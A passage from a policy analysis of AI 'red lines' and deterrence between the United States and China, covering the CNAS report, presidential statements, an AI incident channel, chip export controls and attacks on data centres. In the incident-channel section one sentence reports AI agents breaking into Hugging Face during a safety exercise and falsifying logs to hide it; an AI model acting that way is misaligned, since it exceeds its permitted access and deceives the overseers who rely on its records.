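One disagreement is about what would happen if nobody announced anything, and it could lead people who agree on how announcements work to give opposite advice. Suppose that an announced policy of sabotage leaves a 20 per cent chance of an attack. If governments would otherwise have attacked 40 per cent of the time, as Hendrycks and Khoja might expect, the announcement halves the danger. If they would have attacked only 5 per cent of the time, which is closer to Mazarr's view, the announcement quadruples it.

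They also differ over whether a lead in AI could become decisive before others had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could produce such a lead, and Tan builds one into the payoffs in his model. Fearon and Mazarr doubt it. If a lead can become decisive, a state has reason to set its threshold early and accept some risk in enforcing it. If leads remain temporary, the state can wait, compete and make itself harder to attack. But the fear of losing control of AI could justify intervention even if no country would ever gain a decisive lead.

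The next disagreement is about how the target would react to sabotage. MAIM works only if the target treats a limited attack as a warning and slows down. Wildeford and Delaney think it might instead treat the attack as the start of a war, or retaliate so severely that the prospect would deter other states from sabotaging it in the first place. Past crises offer little guidance, since no nuclear power has openly attacked another's most valuable industry to keep it from getting ahead.

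Finally, they disagree about whether a state that held back would be safe. Patell and Guest think partial reassurance may be enough, but in Root's basic game no announcement could provide it, however early or precise.

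## Observed conduct: what governments have said and done about AI

No government seems to have announced which AI developments by a rival would make it intervene, though strategists have debated such announcements since March 2025. Neither the United States nor China did so in the statements they issued around their 2026 summits. Russia has been no more specific. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but he did not say what Russia would do about another country's lead. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, comes a little closer to a red line for AI. It allows a nuclear response to an attack on state or military sites that would disrupt Russia's nuclear forces. That could cover a cyberattack run by AI, but it would not cover building the AI.

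This silence is hard to interpret. A government might have warned its rival privately, as Kurizaki's model implies it should, without outsiders knowing. A sentence in a Chinese or Russian military journal could also have gone unnoticed abroad. The lack of known sabotage does not show that saying nothing is safe, because sabotage of a training run would probably be secret, and until 2026 there was little automated research to sabotage. Outsiders can, however, observe how governments and their newspapers have reacted to things that resemble a threshold.

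### A recommendation received as a threat

The nearest thing to an American signal came from outside the government. *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, who worked in the Obama White House, said at an event the following week that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening.

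This is advice to find a threshold, which must happen before anyone decides to announce one. In September 1962, McNamara likewise resisted a firm statement on Cuba until the government had agreed what it would do.

Much of the rest of the CNAS report suggests that the exercise would be difficult. CNAS divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. A threat to prevent AGI would have to take effect by the second phase, but CNAS warns that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. CNAS also thinks that AGI is not yet the guiding aim in Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, and that a state that built AGI might fail to turn it into power. An official who accepted all this would find it hard to say what an attack was meant to prevent or when it should happen. Hendrycks and Khoja had already rejected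 AGI as a red line.

The possible responses look much like MAIM's escalation ladder. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers sabotage by infiltrators or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and treats missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. TechRadar also quotes a passage about sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems". The United States is currently the leading state, so a Chinese planner could apply that passage to American systems.

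Chinese media responded within days. The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It stressed that former officials had founded CNAS and that its ideas might end up in policy. It added that because China and the United States were nuclear powers, the meaning of a strike on Chinese data centres "needs no elaboration". *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, called the idea reckless in the extreme, apparently borrowing the phrase from an American critic, the arms analyst William Hartung.

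The Global Times warned that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids might now be labelled a strategic threat. It did not ask which step would bring an attack, or what a Chinese laboratory could safely do. The article cited Stokes's admission that strikes could escalate, but as further evidence of how dangerous he was. CNAS had proposed only an exercise, but its first hostile readers found no assurance in it that anything was safe. A clear statement of what the United States would leave alone might have helped, though an indignant editorial writer could easily have ignored that too.

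The newspaper's reply also contained a threat. It mentioned nuclear weapons but left China's response ambiguous, much as the United States did in its 2018 nuclear review. The threat was a loose, unofficial Chinese version of the American promise of massive retaliation against saboteurs that Wildeford and Delaney had described.

The outraged editorial is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders concluded, because a state newspaper has other reasons to publish outrage. Xi Jinping still went to Washington three weeks later. If Chinese planners took the report seriously, its most important effect may have been a decision to disperse or protect computers, which nobody outside China would have seen.

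### What the presidents have said

President Trump has said a great deal about AI, but almost none of it concerns what China must not do. At the United Nations on 22 September, he said people should call the technology "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. His administration has since used the new name, or "SI", for AI of every kind. This creates a small problem for drawing red lines, because an official American warning against a rival's "superintelligence" could now, read literally, cover an ordinary Chinese chatbot.

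Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit, however, he accused Beijing of wanting to halt American progress and said that a country in the lead does not open up its work to the other side, according to Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*. MK.ru's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026) reports that a few days later he said the race would have a winner and a loser and that he doubted anyone could come second.

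At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The Hindustan Times printed "robust regulation", which would be a much broader objection, but the longer transcript in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also has "globalist".

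Trump's refusal to allow regulation is the closest of these remarks to a threat, and it is aimed at rules rather than a foreign laboratory. The remarks could still affect a threshold that either country sets later. Mueller had advised the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for it, but Trump has publicly told that country's main rival that second place does not exist.

He has also made it harder for the United States to back down. If China warned the United States early against automating AI research, stopping would embarrass a president who had promised to keep the lead. In the timing example, raising the penalty for backing down early from 0 to 5 raises the limit from 0.40 to 0.50, so the Chinese threat would have to be more believable to work. The effect would be smaller if voters regarded these statements as ordinary boasting, as some Chinese officials probably do.

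Xi has emphasised different points. In Shanghai in July he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran. At the White House he called for AI to always remain under human control, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeats the principle in its account of the talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

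Taken literally, that principle would forbid a laboratory from handing its research over entirely to AI systems, which is close to the line Hendrycks and Khoja proposed. Xi did not go that far or say what would happen to a country that ignored the principle, and Chinese diplomats have applied it mainly to weapons. It has no definition or penalty for now, but it might one day become the kind of shared standard to which Brundage would attach penalties.

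The two governments also say they want "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the May summit and found that Washington used the term for a set of deals, while Beijing used it for a doctrine. She calls this a mutually useful ambiguity, and it did let both leaders go home satisfied. The ambiguity would be less useful in a crisis, when each government might accuse the other of violating an understanding they had never shared. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints the White House's account of the September visit, shows that the phrase was still in use that autumn.

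### A channel for AI incidents

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. It did produce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The American and Chinese announcements, compared in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one refers throughout to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI".

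Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had raised the idea with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before the summit. Finance officials are in charge because the trade negotiators already met often and had a dependable way of talking, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis predicts that AI diplomacy will therefore lean towards trade questions such as export controls. Those officials may be less well placed to handle a suspected attack on a laboratory, because intelligence agencies would hold the evidence.

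Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI programme. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that give rivals a clearer view of each other and so reduce the danger of accidental escalation. Bessent described a similar purpose on 10 November. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

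The governments must still decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. AI agents have already carried out break-ins. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government will need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents to it before it can report them to the other.

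Agreeing on which AI events warrant a telephone call would give two governments useful practice for agreeing on more dangerous thresholds. They would have to describe each event precisely enough for both to recognise it, and a mistake would lead only to an unnecessary call.

The channel could also help with one of MAIM's worst problems, the difficulty of telling sabotage from accident, but mostly when a government volunteers information. If an American training run failed mysteriously and Washington asked Beijing whether it was responsible, a denial would be weak evidence, because most guilty governments would deny it too. A government that volunteers that one of its country's AI agents has escaped and is attacking foreign networks is easier to believe, because the admission is embarrassing. Even then, a saboteur might pass off a deliberate attack as an escape.

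Crisis communication also depends on someone answering. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused their American counterparts' calls. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites the China scholar Carla Freeman, who explains that no Chinese official wants to speak until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. The same article describes experts' fears of an AI-run attack that leaves a government minutes to decide.

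#### Red lines for one's own conduct

Two experts from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 published proposals in September that they call red lines. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He would also add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

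These lines restrict what a government does with its own AI. Nobody threatens to attack a state that crosses them, so they create no commitment trap and give a rival no reason to harden its laboratories. They also build on the agreement Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

These proposals would do little, however, to prevent the kind of attack MAIM envisages. Sisson's rule would still allow a president to launch a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre, provided a person gave the order. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because malicious code looks much the same whether a person or a program released it. Jiang recognises part of this difficulty and asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments do not use the same words to excuse different degrees of autonomy. Neither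 government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

### Chip limits and the chips designed to fit them

American export controls on AI chips are the best recent example of precise public thresholds. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded two limits at once. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second between chips.

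Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training AI, performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the restrictions applied to it. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with slower connections.

| Rule | Limit | Nvidia's chip for China | How it fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
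| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 together with 600 GB/s | A800 | Score still 4,992, connections cut from 600 to 400 GB/s |
| October 2022 | The same | H800 | Score still about 15,800, connections cut from 900 to 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Score of 4,800, with lighter controls starting at 2,400 for some chips | H20 | Score of 2,368 |

The Commerce Department took a year to close the first gap. In October 2023 it dropped the test of connection speed, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800. It also limited performance per unit of chip area, so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under the new lower limit. The H20 was much slower at calculation than the best chips, but the rule did not restrict memory speed, and the H20 could move data in and out of memory faster than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip when the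 rule came out. This made it good at running finished models. In April 2025, eighteen months after the revision, Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 too.

DeepSeek built R1, the model that surprised American officials in January 2025, on V3, which it said it had trained using 2,048 H800s. The first gap allowed these chips, which were designed to comply with an American rule. In Altman and Miller's terms, the first limit was incomplete, because it covered only chips that failed two tests, and a manufacturer could avoid it by changing a chip to pass one of them.

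Precise limits can still be useful because, as in the earlier comparison of precise and vague lines, a rival that stops just below a limit has been restrained. The H20's score was less than a sixth of the H800's, so the second limit held Chinese buyers well below what they could have had. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and favours strict controls, calls the policy incredibly successful. It attributes China's progress to talent, the exploitation of loopholes and copying from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this judgement, but at least the loopholes are documented.

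The controls did worse at assurance and consistency. Chinese companies that had planned around the H20 lost access to it even though they had obeyed the published limit. Washington allowed sales again that summer, and in August arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20. A rival would have learned from this that the line could move in either direction for reasons unrelated to its own behaviour.

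China's response resembled the hardening that an early warning can provoke. It sped up work on its own chips, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which chipmakers need, according to MK.ru. The White House was still trying to resolve American shortages in September 2026. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect that further curbs will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls probably sped up this effort rather than caused it.

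Unlike MAIM's thresholds, these bound the seller, an American company under American law, and the penalty for crossing them was a refused licence. The Commerce Department could therefore publish a limit, discover the gap and correct it a year later with little harm done. Revising a limit would be much more awkward for a government that had promised to sabotage any laboratory that reached it. If its rival stopped at 2,368 and the government then lowered the limit to 2,000, it would be threatening a programme that had complied.

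### Attacks on data centres

In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, early in the war that grew out of the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. TechRadar reports that the attacks knocked some American military capabilities offline, but gives no details.

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, the forum post that set out the delay model, had said it was unclear what military options middle powers have for slowing the two leaders. The Iranian attacks provide a small part of the answer. Iran was under heavy bombardment and had a far weaker military than its opponent, but it could still hit buildings owned by one of the largest American technology companies. Private ownership and civilian customers did not protect them. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that data centres are exposed, at least within range of an enemy's missiles and drones.

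Iran's attack on the data centres is weak evidence for the rest of their argument. Iran was already at war, as most states were when they attacked nuclear plants. It had little obvious reason to want to slow American AI research, and it is not known to have drawn a red line that the data centres had crossed. The United States was already bombing Iran, so its reaction does not show how it would respond to a similar attack in peacetime. The damage also did not visibly slow the leading laboratories, and METR found Anthropic's progress speeding up a few months later.

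The targets' location also limits the comparison. Iran struck sites in small states without nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on the main campuses of an American or Chinese laboratory would hit the territory of a nuclear power, the danger the Global Times pointed to. *Data Center Warfare*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, predicts that most American and Chinese data centres will stay inside their owners' borders, where only the most aggressive strategic attacks would reach them.

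The attacks may also change how data centres are built and defended. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls them increasingly valuable targets for physical attack and urges Congress to update their security. Protecting them against Iranian drones or local intruders would be sensible, but under MAIM, Beijing could interpret the same walls and air defences as preparation for a bid for dominance.

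Investors are still putting money into the region. The Modern War Institute reports that cheap energy has attracted plans for data centres in Saudi Arabia and Oman that would each draw several gigawatts. If American laboratories move important training runs there, a rival could disable part of an American programme without attacking American soil. A limited physical attack there would be more tempting than any action against a data centre in Texas, and the US government would have to decide whether its threats of retaliation covered a data centre in Oman.
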